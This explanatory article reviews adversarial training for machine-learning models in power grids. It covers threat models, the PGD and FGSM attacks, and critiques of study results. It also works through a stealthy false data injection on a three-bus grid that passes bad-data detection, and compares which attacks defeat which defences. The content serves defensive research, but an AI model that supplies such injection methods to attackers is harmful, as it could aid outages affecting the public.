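# Why adversarial training is hard to deploy in power grids: explainability, fixed attack assumptions and training time

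## What are power cyber-physical systems and adversarial training?

A power cyber-physical system is an electricity grid together with the sensors, communication networks, software and controls that run it. The physical part consists of generators, substations, power lines and smaller sources such as solar panels and batteries. The cyber part takes measurements from the physical part, sends them to a control room and carries commands back. Researchers have proposed machine-learning models for many tasks in the cyber part, and some grid operators now use them. However, a small, deliberate change to the input of such a model can cause a wrong output.

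Adversarial training defends against this weakness by training a model on deliberately altered inputs paired with the correct answers, so that it learns to resist them. The method began with image classifiers in 2014, and power-grid researchers have since tried it on intrusion detectors, stability assessors, forecasters and control agents. Writers on grid security commonly name three barriers to using it in practice: operators and auditors cannot see why the model makes its decisions, the protection covers only the attacks that the designers assumed, and training takes longer.

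### From the meter to the control room

An instrument measures the power flowing through a transmission line, and a remote terminal unit, a small industrial computer in a substation, collects this reading along with others, such as voltages and the positions of circuit breakers. The unit sends them to the control centre, where SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software gathers readings from the whole grid. Some substations also have phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current many times a second with a precise time stamp. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, point out that these digital links have joined the information network and the physical equipment, which used to be separate targets. The attacks on the Ukrainian grid in 2015 and 2016 showed that a purely digital intrusion can cause large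 power outages.

The incoming readings contain noise and occasional errors. State estimation uses them to calculate voltages and angles across the grid. Bad-data detection then flags readings that differ from the estimated state by more than noise explains. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes state estimation as a step between data collection and the applications that use the data, including machine-learning models.

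Five tasks come up repeatedly in research on attacks and defences. Intrusion detection searches network traffic, physical measurements or both for signs of an attack. The detector that Hoque and colleagues built describes each half-second window by 34 numbers, 22 from physical measurements and 12 from network traffic, and uses them to classify the window as normal operation or one of five kinds of attack. Voltage stability assessment predicts whether voltages will recover after a disturbance. Engineers traditionally do this by simulating the grid's behaviour over time, but a trained model can do it with much less computation. Load forecasting predicts how much electricity customers will use. Fault classification identifies the kind of disturbance recorded in a set of waveforms, such as a short circuit. In topology control, a reinforcement-learning agent, which is a program that learns by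 trial and error, chooses which switches to open or close to reroute power.

Despite the number of papers, it is hard to establish how much of this runs in real control rooms. The evidence is strongest for forecasting. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, lists applications in operations and planning at ERCOT and other grid operators, and links machine learning to more accurate forecasts. It describes decision support only as something such models can offer. On stability, Zhang and colleagues report that a European project, iTesla, developed a toolbox to assess whether the continent's transmission system would withstand disturbances, and that engineers validated a similar method with the Entergy system in New Orleans. Both use decision trees, models that reach an answer through a sequence of simple tests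 on the input. However, operators do not necessarily use a validated tool every day.

The evidence of deployment is weaker for intrusion detection. *Redefining Adversarial Dynamics* (2025), a review of attack and defence in power cyber-physical systems published as a preprint without peer review, describes anomaly detection as one of the most widely adopted AI defences in the field but names no installation that uses it. It also reports that many utilities and regulators hesitate to deploy AI-driven defences and prefer static, proven technology. Fault classification and topology control still seem to be at the research stage. Zhang and colleagues note that the French transmission operator RTE aims to use machine learning to run its network safely and autonomously, but this is a goal rather than evidence of deployment. Xie finds in *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*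 that studies across the field still rely heavily on offline accuracy and a limited set of simulated scenarios.

### Adversarial examples, threat models and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model give a wrong output. Chen, Tan and Deka (2018), in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, gave an early demonstration on grid tasks. They trained a small neural network to classify voltage signals as normal, sags, impulses or distortions. The network classified 97.5 per cent of the test signals correctly. When they made small changes to 40 per cent of the entries in each signal, accuracy fell to 67.5 per cent.

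The second model forecast the energy use of a simulated twelve-storey office building from temperatures, occupancy and solar radiation. Its average error was 5.29 per cent on unaltered data. Changing the temperature settings by 0.35 per cent and the occupancy figures by 2.44 per cent raised the error to 25.90 per cent. These are small cases (the test set for the voltage signals held only 200), so they show that the weakness exists on grid data but give little indication of how often it would matter on a running grid.

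Any such result depends on a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who has data of the same kind as the operator but no access to the operator's model. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses it to compute changes to the inputs, and relies on those changes also working against the operator's model. The attacker can alter the inputs but not the model itself, and wants the model to produce a wrong output without alerting the operator.

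Researchers express that last condition as a perturbation budget, the largest change to the input that the threat model allows. They usually write it as ε and measure the change with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. The maximum norm is the largest individual change, so a budget of 0.1 lets every reading move by up to 0.1. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Another measure is the number of changed readings, which on a grid corresponds roughly to the number of meters an attacker must control.

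### What adversarial training computes

Ordinary training adjusts the weights of a model, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the average loss on the training data is low. The loss is a score that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. Chen and colleagues observed that an attacker solves the mirror image of this problem. Training searches over the weights to make the loss small, while the attacker searches over the inputs to make it large. Adversarial training combines both searches in one objective:

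min over w of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f_w(x + δ), y ) ]

For an input x with correct label y, the inner part of the formula looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that gives the model f the highest loss L. E is the expected value, in practice the average over the training data. The outer part chooses the weights w that minimize this average worst-case loss. The label y stays the same throughout, so a falsified record of an attack is still labeled as an attack.

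For a neural network nobody can normally solve the inner problem exactly, because the loss has many peaks and valleys. Training programs therefore use an approximate attack, most often projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes several small steps up the loss and returns to the allowed budget after each:

δ ← Π_ε ( δ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

Here α is the step size, ∇ₓL is the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each reading), and Π_ε brings the result back within the budget. The training round below uses illustrative numbers, with two rescaled readings, a budget of 0.10 under the maximum norm and a step size of 0.04.

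1. The program takes a batch of clean inputs with their correct labels.
2. It gives each input a random starting perturbation within the budget, say δ = (0.03, −0.05).
3. It computes the gradient at the altered input. Suppose that raising the first reading and lowering the second would both increase the loss.
4. It moves each reading one step in that direction, which gives δ = (0.07, −0.09). Both values lie within the budget, so they stand.
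5. It computes a new gradient and steps again. If the directions have not changed, the result is (0.11, −0.13), which exceeds the budget, and the program cuts it back to (0.10, −0.10). On a third step the slope for the second reading might reverse. The perturbation would then become (0.10, −0.06).
6. After a fixed number of steps the program keeps the altered input, pairs it with the original label and calculates the loss. Only now does it change the weights, by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss averaged over the batch.

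In the next round, the program takes a new batch and computes its perturbations against the updated weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the repeated steps with a single one. It takes less computation but can miss perturbations that a longer search would find. Many versions also keep some clean inputs in each batch. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) describes adversarial training as joint training on unaltered and adversarial examples, and classes it as an empirical defence. Certified defences, by contrast, guarantee mathematically that no change within a stated limit alters the output.

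The procedure assumes that the training data contain labelled examples of every class, but grid data often do not. *Towards a more secure reconstruction-based anomaly detection model* (Jahromi, Khalaf and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in the protection of power transformers. A protective relay disconnects a transformer when the current entering it differs too much from the current leaving it, so an attacker who falsifies the readings can trigger a disconnection without a fault. The paper uses models trained to compress and then reconstruct records of genuine faults, and it treats any record that the model reconstructs badly as suspicious.

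Such a model trains only on genuine records, so it has no malicious samples to alter and relabel. Jahromi and colleagues created their own starting samples, generated adversarial versions of them and trained the model to reconstruct those versions poorly. They tested the method on a benchmark system in a real-time simulator rather than in a working substation.

Researchers judge the results of adversarial training by several scores. Clean accuracy, a model's accuracy on unmanipulated inputs, matters because adversarial training can lower it. Accuracy alone can mislead where attacks are rare. If one record in a hundred is an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99 per cent accurate but catches no attacks. Studies of detectors therefore also report recall, the share of real attacks that a detector catches, and macro-F1, which scores each class from 0 to 1 based on missed cases and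 false alarms, then averages those scores with equal weight for each class.

### State estimation and stealthy false data

On a grid, an altered reading must usually get past state estimation before it reaches a model. The simplest version of the calculation uses the DC model, which despite its name describes an alternating-current grid. It treats voltage magnitudes as constant, ignores losses and assumes that voltage angles differ only slightly from place to place. The readings then depend on the angles in a linear way:

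z = Hx + e

The vector z lists the meter readings and x the unknown angles. The matrix H records how much each reading changes when each angle changes, and e is the noise. Grids normally have more readings than unknowns, and this surplus makes it possible to check the readings against one another. The usual estimate is the weighted least-squares solution

x̂ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹ HᵀR⁻¹ z

where R holds the noise variances of the meters, so that accurate meters count for more. Bad-data detection looks at the residual r = z − Hx̂, the part of the readings that the estimate fails to explain. If its length exceeds a threshold that reflects the expected noise, the check raises a flag.

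A grid with three buses shows how this works. A bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect. Three lines join the buses in a triangle, each with a reactance (opposition to alternating current) of 0.1 p.u. The abbreviation "p.u." stands for "per unit", which means that engineers divide each quantity by an agreed base value so they can compare equipment of very different sizes. With a base of 100 megawatts (MW), a flow of 0.2 p.u. is 20 MW. Bus 1 is the reference, so its angle is zero by definition. The unknowns are the angles θ₂ and θ₃ at buses 2 and 3, in radians.

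In the DC model, the flow on a line equals the difference between the angles at its ends, divided by the reactance. The flow from bus 1 to bus 2 is P12 = (0 − θ₂)/0.1 = −10θ₂. Similarly, P13 = −10θ₃ and P23 = 10θ₂ − 10θ₃. These coefficients form the rows of H. Suppose the true angles are θ₂ = −0.03 and θ₃ = −0.05, and the meters have no noise. The third column of numbers below comes from an attacker who wants the angle at bus 2 to appear 0.02 radians higher than it is.

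| Flow | Row of H | True reading (p.u.) | Change a (p.u.) | Falsified reading (p.u.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P12 | (−10, 0) | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| P13 | (0, −10) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| P23 | (10, −10) | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.4 |

Three readings for two unknowns allow one check. Because the reactances are equal, P12 and P23 must add up to P13. The true readings pass, since 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If one meter were wrong, say P12 at 0.1 with the others unchanged, the sum would be 0.3 instead of 0.5. With equally accurate meters, the least-squares estimate would spread this mismatch over the three readings and leave a residual of length 0.115 p.u., far above meter noise of around 0.01. The falsified readings in the last column also pass, since 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

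This is no accident of the numbers. The change has the form a = Hc, where c = (0.02, 0) is the shift in the angles that the attacker wants to produce. If x̂ is the estimate from the honest readings, the falsified ones give

(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹ HᵀR⁻¹ (z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂, exactly the old one. The estimate absorbs the whole falsification. Noise makes no difference to the argument, because whatever residual the noise produced before the attack remains afterwards. Hoque and colleagues, who credit the result to Liu, Ning and Reiter, checked it on a simulated grid of 14 buses. The residual stood at 0.0039 with and without the attack, and the difference of about 10⁻¹⁴ was computer rounding.

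Falsifying meter readings is called false data injection. It is stealthy when the false readings agree with one another and pass bad-data detection. In the small example, 0.3 p.u. actually arrives at bus 2 and 0.2 leaves it, so customers there consume 10 MW. After the falsification, 0.1 appears to arrive and 0.4 to leave, so the control room estimates that bus 2 generates 30 MW. A trustworthy meter of the net power at bus 2 would expose the contradiction.

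This result requires the attacker to know H, which means knowing the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. Hoque and colleagues call such full, current knowledge both the strongest and the standard assumption in the literature. Real control rooms also tend to use the full alternating-current equations, in which readings depend nonlinearly on the state, so an injection that is stealthy in the DC model will generally leave some trace. An attacker who knows the full equations h can still choose a false but consistent state xₐ and add h(xₐ) − h(x) to the readings, which again leaves the residual unchanged. An attack is physically feasible if its falsified readings still obey the power-flow equations.

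A stealthy injection evades the residual check used in bad-data detection and requires no machine learning. Researchers build learned detectors partly because the residual check cannot catch such injections. An adversarial example is an input that misleads a learned model, though the literature sometimes conflates it with a stealthy injection. An attacker who faces both defenses has to find a change that passes bad-data detection and also misleads the model. Zhang and colleagues add that the change must be quick to compute and have some effect on the grid to be worthwhile.

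### The barriers as the literature states them

The most widespread complaint is about explainability. *Redefining Adversarial Dynamics*, the June 2025 preprint, says that many detectors are black boxes that give operators no reason for an alert, which makes it harder to decide what to do and which alert to handle first. Hoque and colleagues say the same of the strongest detectors that combine network and physical data, which are mostly deep or graph neural networks. Bo (2025), in *A Review of Detection, Evolution, and Data Reconstruction Strategies*, lists poor interpretability among the problems of existing methods for detecting false data, and Xie adds that auditors find it difficult to trace how a black-box model might fail. One common response is feature attribution, which explains a single output by assigning each input a share of the contribution to it.

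Adversarial training is criticised for its fixed attack assumptions because the designer must choose the attack method and budget before training. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026), a survey of communication networks rather than grids, states that defences of this kind add no computation once the model is running, but their effect depends critically on how well the assumed threat model matches the conditions of use. The June 2025 preprint adds that most models learn from historical data and then stay fixed, while attackers observe the defence and change their methods. If a defender adopts adversarial training, the attacker may turn to poisoning, which corrupts the training data or the model's updates instead of the inputs. The attacker may also design an adaptive attack against that particular defence, or a cross-domain attack, which manipulates physical measurements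 together with network traffic or software.

The preprint describes slow convergence as a limitation of reinforcement-learning defences, whose agents need many iterations to arrive at an effective policy. This may be impractical when threats change quickly. The preprint does not make this claim about adversarial training, which it mentions only in passing. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) reports a related difficulty with agents that must keep voltage and line loading within limits. Under worst-case attacks, there may be no action that satisfies every limit, and the agent then has nothing useful to learn from. The claim that adversarial training itself converges slowly, meaning that training runs for a long time before the model stops improving, rests on the inner search. With ten PGD steps, the program computes ten additional gradients for every update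 of the weights. Whether the delay matters depends on how soon a task needs a new model.

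## How well does adversarial training protect grid models?

On grid data, adversarial training can restore almost all the accuracy lost to an attack, at least when the test repeats the attack used in training. In *AI-driven cybersecurity framework for anomaly detection in power systems*, Vignes, Sri Harini and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network) to separate normal operation from attacks on a simulated grid. An LSTM is a neural network that processes records in sequence and retains information from earlier ones. The data come from a testbed at Texas A&M University, where an intruder on the link between control centre and substations falsifies commands and measurements. Each record combines network traffic with physical readings.

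On unaltered test records the LSTM was 99.80 per cent accurate. FGSM, a one-step attack, reduced this to 95.15 per cent with a budget of ε = 0.02. Training the detector on a mixture of clean and FGSM-altered records raised its accuracy under the attack to 99.39 per cent. The test set held 405 normal records and 90 attacks, so the three percentages correspond to 1, 24 and 3 errors. The last 3 errors were all missed attacks, so the adversarially trained detector caught 87 of 90. Accuracy alone does not determine the undefended detector's recall under FGSM, which could be anywhere from 73 per cent, if all 24 errors were missed attacks, to 100 per cent, if all were false alarms.

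A test of this kind can show that the model learned to classify unseen records altered in one particular way, but not how it would handle an attacker who takes more steps, uses a larger budget or searches differently. A model may pass because its output is stable around each record, or because training has changed the loss so that the slope FGSM follows no longer points towards the nearby inputs that would fool it. Only a stronger search can tell these cases apart. Vignes and colleagues also suggest that FGSM examples can serve as a proxy for unknown attacks. That seems optimistic, since a new kind of intrusion need not look like a familiar record with every value shifted by 0.02.

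They also tried a stronger search, PGD, with budgets of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 and up to 30 steps. They report accuracies of 91.2, 90.1 and 85.1 per cent and describe the performance as stable. But the same table gives identical accuracies and F1 scores for clean data. Clean accuracy should not depend on an attack's budget unless the researchers trained a separate model for each budget. If they did, clean accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 15 percentage points, which contradicts their statement that adversarial training left it unaffected. Otherwise, the attack probably did not work as intended, because 30 steps of PGD rarely leave every score unchanged. For comparison, a detector that labelled all 495 test records normal would be 81.8 per cent accurate.

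The team also ran a model on a small edge-computing board of the kind that might sit in a substation, but it was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, rather than the hardened LSTM.

### Malicious changes in electricity demand

An attacker can also disturb the grid without falsifying meter readings. *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training* (Madabhushi and Dewri, 2025) considers an attacker who takes over thermostats, water heaters and car chargers in many homes and switches them on together, so the meters correctly record a real surge. In a simulation of a nine-bus grid under unfavourable conditions, a sustained extra load of 30 MW pulled the frequency below 58.2 hertz and caused a generator to fail, but brief or scattered surges of the same size did not.

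The detector works in a single household. A neural network forecasts the next reading from the previous sixty, and the system raises an alarm when the forecast error is large compared with past errors. Once a surge enters those sixty readings, the forecast rises with it and the surge begins to look normal. When the surge ends, the forecast stays high for a while and ordinary consumption looks suspicious. Before adversarial training, the simplest network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), caught 55 per cent of the attacked readings and raised false alarms on 48 per cent of the normal ones. An LSTM caught 51 per cent with 44 per cent false alarms, so both did little better than guessing.

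Madabhushi and Dewri changed the standard training procedure by altering only the latest of the sixty readings, and only in 5 per cent of the training examples. They altered it by 4 to 13 kilowatts, about what a large household appliance draws. They also reversed the attack step so that it lowers the loss instead of raising it, and kept the consumption in the unaltered series as the correct answer. This teaches the network not to follow a sudden jump. The training is closer to practice with realistic surges than to the worst-case search in the standard objective, so the results are weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who studies it and optimizes against it.

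The test went well beyond the training examples, covering 2,000 attack patterns that added between 1 and 100 kilowatts to between 5 and 100 per cent of the readings. Adversarial training reportedly improved the MLP by 70 per cent and made it comparable to a much more complex network. A relative gain of that size would raise a detection rate of 55 per cent to about 93 per cent. However, some other combinations of network and training method became worse, and some attack patterns still escaped detection.

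The alarm threshold also limits how useful the result is in practice. The MLP's threshold is the 80th percentile of its scores on clean validation data, so one in five of those clean readings exceeds it. With a reading every minute, that rate would mean about twelve false alarms an hour in a household that is not under attack.

### Voltage stability under six attacks

Earlier work on voltage stability assessment tested attacks and defences more broadly. *On Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Learning-Based Grid Voltage Stability Assessment*, by Song, Tan and colleagues, extends a 2021 conference paper. They used commercial software to simulate 6,536 voltage trajectories on the New England system, a standard research model with 10 generators and 39 buses. In each simulation, a short circuit occurs at a random bus and lasts 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, until protection disconnects one or two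 lines. The input is 3,900 numbers, the voltages at all 39 buses sampled 100 times during the following second. A convolutional neural network (CNN), which scans the data with small filters, classifies the grid as stable or unstable.

The CNN reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on 1,000 validation trajectories. If the CNN misses an instability, it can delay protective action and let a disturbance grow into a blackout. A false alarm can cut off customers for no reason.

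Song and colleagues tried six attacks. Four are input-specific, so the attacker computes a new perturbation for each trajectory. These are FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary, and Carlini-Wagner also searches for a small change but uses a different optimization. The other two attacks are universal, so the attacker prepares a perturbation in advance and adds it to any trajectory. The universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) accumulates DeepFool changes over many examples, while the universal adversarial network (UAN) is a second neural network trained to generate the perturbation.

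The limit on changes was 0.2 p.u., a fifth of the nominal voltage. This is generous to the attacker, since the paper treats a bus as recovered when its voltage is within about 10 per cent of nominal. Random noise within the same limit left accuracy at 99.3 per cent, while FGSM on all buses reduced it to 45.4 per cent, so the size of the changes alone does not explain the drop.

The damage depended heavily on how many buses an attack altered. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model (a white-box attack), none of the input-specific attacks did much harm at 15 buses or fewer. At 20 buses, FGSM reduced accuracy to 45.5 per cent and PGD to 57.6 per cent. The UAN had a similar threshold, with accuracy falling from 99.2 per cent at 15 buses to 62.8 per cent at 20. The UAP needed 25 buses to reduce accuracy to 50.0 per cent, and DeepFool reduced it to 8.0 per cent at 35. The Carlini-Wagner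 attack, often considered one of the strongest against image classifiers, had no effect until it could alter all 39 buses.

From these results, the researchers derive a rule of thumb that an attacker must compromise about half the buses. They tested only one set of buses for each number of compromised buses. There are more than 635 million ways to choose 10 buses out of 39, too many to test them all. An attacker who knew which buses influence the CNN most might need to compromise fewer.

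Song and colleagues used a lighter form of adversarial training, adding a fixed set of 1,000 FGSM or PGD examples to the training data. They also tested APE-GAN, a separate network that tries to remove perturbations from the input before the classifier sees it, and a combination of APE-GAN with PGD training. The table shows whether each defence kept accuracy above 80 per cent. The first answer in each cell is for white-box attacks and the second is for black-box attacks, in which the attacker computes perturbations on a substitute model. A dash means the black-box attack was too weak to need a defence.

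| Attack | Type | FGSM training | PGD training | APE-GAN | APE-GAN and PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | input-specific | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / no | yes / yes |
| PGD | input-specific | no / yes | yes / yes | yes / no | yes / yes |
| DeepFool | input-specific | no / – | no / – | no / – | no / – |
| Carlini-Wagner | input-specific | yes / – | yes / – | yes / – | yes / – |
| UAP | universal | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / no | no / no |
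| UAN | universal | no / yes | yes / yes | no / no | yes / yes |

The column for FGSM training supports the concern about testing a model with the same attack used to train it. The FGSM-trained network scored 98.6 per cent against FGSM, similar to the LSTM of Vignes and colleagues, but fell below 80 per cent against white-box PGD on 35 or more buses.

PGD training did better and stopped every attack except white-box DeepFool, which cut the hardened network's accuracy to as low as 1.4 per cent. The 80 per cent criterion is also lenient for a model that starts at 99.5 per cent, because a defence can pass with almost one in five assessments wrong. Adding APE-GAN to the PGD-hardened network weakened its defence against the UAP, apparently because the cleaning step sometimes damages the input.

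### How credible are the attacks that get through?

Song and colleagues doubt that DeepFool, the attack that defeats PGD training, would be easy to carry out. It needs the complete trajectory before it can compute a perturbation. An attacker would have to intercept the readings from all buses on their way to the control centre, hold them back, calculate the change and send on the falsified version without arousing suspicion. The attacker would also have to break the encryption on the links or obtain the keys.

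An attacker can prepare a universal perturbation from old training data and apply it without live readings, either over the communication links or by electromagnetic interference with the sensors. The stealthy injection a = Hc needs no live readings either, so the authors consider the two threats equally credible. They give little weight to secrecy about the model, because a patient intruder could obtain its weights or training data by deceiving employees, and four of the six attacks worked from a substitute model anyway (although the substitute had the same architecture and training data as the target).

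Work on a different grid task supports this ranking. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition*, attacked a CNN that sorts voltage and current signals into 17 classes, such as sags, harmonics and flicker. A signal-specific attack based on DeepFool took 0.22 seconds to compute per signal, while adding a ready-made universal perturbation took less than two millionths of a second. The universal perturbation also transferred better, misleading the target in 73 to 76 per cent of cases when computed on a substitute model, compared with 4 to 5 per cent for the signal-specific attack.

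Whether PGD training protects a grid model well enough depends largely on what access attackers could have to the grid's communications, which machine learning cannot establish. PGD training met the 80 per cent standard against universal attacks in every case that Song and colleagues tried, but the same network is almost always wrong if an attacker can read and replace the voltages from most buses in real time. Song and colleagues say that operators cannot ignore this possibility. They exclude an intruder inside the control centre who has every reading, because such a person would simply falsify the stability verdict instead. That is reasonable if the verdict is as easy to reach as the measurements, but an operator may well protect the two differently.

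Accuracy as low as 1.4 per cent is to be expected under DeepFool because, unlike FGSM and PGD, it has no fixed budget and keeps going until it finds a change that works. The size of that change is more informative. In Tian and colleagues' own model, the average perturbation grew from 0.5 per cent of the size of the signal before adversarial training to roughly 1.5 per cent after three rounds of retraining. The defence made the attacker's task harder, but a perturbation too small to notice by eye might still succeed.

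### An ensemble that asks for help

Because neither adversarial training nor APE-GAN stopped DeepFool, Song and colleagues built a defence from many models. The version they recommend has 39 small networks, each of which takes the voltage of a single bus as input. During use, dropout switches off a random fifth of the units in each network, so the networks vary from one run to the next. The system accepts the majority answer unless the networks' answers differ strongly, in which case it treats the trajectory as a possible attack and passes it to a human expert.

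At a false-alarm rate below 8 per cent, the ensemble flagged 73.8 per cent of the adversarial examples and classified the remaining 26.2 per cent correctly, so none succeeded. It has 16 million parameters, compared with 128 million in the single CNN, and takes less than a millisecond when its networks run in parallel on four graphics processors. An alternative with 40 copies of the full CNN flagged 99.2 per cent of the examples, but had over five billion parameters and took about three milliseconds. The weakest version, which applied dropout to one full CNN, flagged or correctly classified 91.5 per cent of the examples, because the sampled networks were too similar to produce conflicting outputs.

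The paper compares the ensemble's 100 per cent with the 1.4 per cent of PGD training, but the two defences faced different attacks. The 1.4 per cent comes from a white-box attack on the hardened network itself. The researchers tested the ensemble only on examples computed against a separate substitute CNN, and black-box DeepFool was weak even against the undefended model, which kept 84.9 per cent accuracy. The experiment did not include a perturbation optimized against all 39 networks together.

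When the recommended ensemble is set to make no mistakes on unflagged attacks, it sends 7.6 per cent of genuine trajectories to the expert. Short-term voltage instability develops within seconds, which is hardly enough time for a person to examine the case. An operator would need an automatic fallback for flagged trajectories, which the paper does not test.

### What it costs in clean accuracy

An adversarially trained model rarely receives manipulated inputs in operation, so even a small drop in accuracy on clean data can outweigh a large gain under attack. The measured drop varies widely between grid studies.

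| Study | Task | Clean score before | Clean score after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Voltage stability, 2 classes | 99.5% accuracy | 99.2% (FGSM), 98.6% (PGD) |
| Hoque and colleagues | False data injection, simulated 14-bus grid | macro-F1 of 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Tian and colleagues | Power quality, 17 classes | 98.46% accuracy | 83.14% |

The loss in the middle row comes from training on physically feasible attacks, and the largest loss is in the study by Tian and colleagues. Their retraining raised accuracy on adversarial signals from 2.09 to 93.26 per cent, but those signals were computed against the original model. Accuracy on clean signals fell by about 15 percentage points on average over repeated runs, with a standard deviation of about 8. In a monitoring system that receives mostly genuine signals, the retrained model would make many more mistakes than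 the original.

The size of the loss is somewhat uncertain. The paper also reports that ten ordinary training runs averaged 92.01 per cent with almost no variation, and it does not explain why the model chosen as the target reached 98.46 per cent. Measured from the lower figure, the loss would be closer to 9 points.

Differences in the task probably explain part of the spread. Song and colleagues separated only two classes, and they added 1,000 altered trajectories to a training set more than four times that size. With 17 classes, some of which combine the same disturbances, the classes are closer together, and a model that learns to ignore small changes may also ignore the ones that distinguish a sag with harmonics from harmonics alone. The budget also matters. When Tian and colleagues trained on FGSM signals with a large budget of 0.5, the model became easier to fool.

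Whether a few percentage points of extra error are acceptable depends on how often the model runs. A stability assessor runs after a fault, which is rare. An intrusion detector that classifies a window every half second makes 172,800 classifications a day, so a one-percentage-point rise in false alarms would add about 1,700 alarms daily.

### Shuffled data and later data

The clean scores themselves may be too high. Hoque and colleagues tested their random forest detector on 1,529 half-second windows, varying only how they split them into training and test data. When they shuffled the windows first, as many studies do, macro-F1 was 0.96. Neighbouring windows are very similar, so a shuffled split puts near-copies of the test windows in the training set. Keeping blocks of time together removed this leak and lowered the score to 0.93.

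They then trained only on earlier windows and tested on later ones, as a detector in use must. The average score over eight such tests was 0.88, with a range of 0.77 to 0.97. A single split that used the first three quarters of each recording for training and the last quarter for testing gave 0.80. No attacker had altered the inputs in any of these tests. Most of the fall in score came from drift, the gradual change in the data over time.

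Four other kinds of model also scored 0.05 to 0.12 lower when the researchers replaced shuffled tests with later data, so the drop was not specific to the random forest. The model that used several successive windows had the highest shuffled score, 0.99, and the largest drop, to 0.87. On later data, the four non-linear models scored within 0.03 of one another, so the test method affected the scores more than the choice among those models did.

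On the same data set, PGD perturbations computed on a substitute model reduced the random forest's macro-F1 from 0.96 to 0.80, and adversarial training raised it to 0.90. Attacks that adapt to the detector did more damage. The 0.10 gain from adversarial training is only slightly larger than the 0.08 difference between scores on shuffled and later data. The scores under attack start from the shuffled baseline of 0.96, so they are probably inflated too.

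Vignes and colleagues used recordings of continuous attack scenarios, so shuffling them would create the same leak. Song and colleagues simulated each trajectory separately, and Tian and colleagues generated their signals from formulas, so neither dataset has neighbouring windows that could leak. Neither has drift, so they can't be used to test how a hardened model performs as data changes over time. Madabhushi and Dewri came closest to real use. They trained on one household's consumption from 2007 and 2008, tested on its 2009 data, and added households in Mexico and Norway.

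A model tested on later data can still rely on shortcuts. In the dataset that Hoque and colleagues used, each kind of attack and normal operation were recorded in separate sessions. A model can learn to recognize the session, for instance by how busy the network was that day, without learning anything about the attack. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat even their lower scores as an upper limit, and say that confirming them would require data with several kinds of attack in one session.

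## Why do standard attack assumptions fit grid data badly?

Adversarial training protects a model against the changes that its designer allows in the inner search, and most grid studies borrow their limit on these changes from image recognition. This limit lets the attacker change every input at once and in any direction, as long as no single change exceeds ε. It is a reasonable way to describe changes to a photograph that nobody would notice. All pixels have the same scale and no physical law ties one to its neighbour, so a photograph with slightly altered pixels is still a possible photograph.

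Zhang and colleagues show that power readings differ from images. Voltages, flows and angles have different meanings, and the laws of physics link them. Readings normally change slowly from one sample to the next because heavy machines have inertia, but their usual range shifts with the season and the operating schedule. An attacker can easily obtain a complete image, but a grid model's full inputs are harder to obtain because they come from meters scattered over a wide area.

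A single ε would suit such data poorly even if the readings were not linked. A change of 0.1 p.u. in the flow on a line may be ordinary variation, while the same change in voltage can take a bus to the edge of its acceptable range. Hoque and colleagues scale ε to the standard deviation of each reading, which deals with the difference in scale but does not account for the links between readings.

### The budget on three buses

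For example, the meters in the three-bus grid from the first section record the flows P12, P13 and P23, and unaltered readings satisfy P12 + P23 = P13. If an attacker changes these readings by a₁₂, a₁₃ and a₂₃, the changes leave a residual of length |a₁₂ + a₂₃ − a₁₃| / √3 in state estimation. The table applies this formula to four attacks under a budget of ε = 0.2 p.u.

| Change to (P12, P13, P23), in p.u. | Largest change | Within the budget? | Residual |
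|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 0, 0) | 0.2 | yes | 0.115 |
| (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 | yes | 0.346 |
| (−0.2, 0, +0.2) | 0.2 | yes | 0 |
| (−0.5, 0, +0.5) | 0.5 | no | 0 |

Changing P12 alone stays within the budget, but bad-data detection would flag the imbalance. The injection in the last row is 2.5 times the budget, yet it leaves no residual. It raises the estimated angle at bus 2 by 0.05 radians, so operators would believe that bus 2 generates 90 MW when its customers consume 10 MW. The budget therefore doesn't match the set of attacks that would escape detection.

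The third row is a stealthy injection that does fit the budget, so the two sets overlap, but only slightly. If bad-data detection flags any residual longer than 0.03, only about 19 per cent of all the changes within the budget, counted equally, would pass. This grid has a single check on its readings, and each further independent check on a larger grid would reduce the share again.

FGSM does worse than a random choice here. It normally moves every reading up or down by the full ε, and three steps of equal size cannot cancel in the balance equation. Every FGSM example on this grid leaves a residual of 0.115 or 0.346. A detector trained on such examples would learn only from inputs that the older check already catches.

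Raising the budget to 0.5 would cover the large injection, but it would also cover too many other sets of readings. From the true readings of (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), it would even reach a grid with no flow on any line. A model that must give the same answer across that whole range can hardly distinguish between operating conditions.

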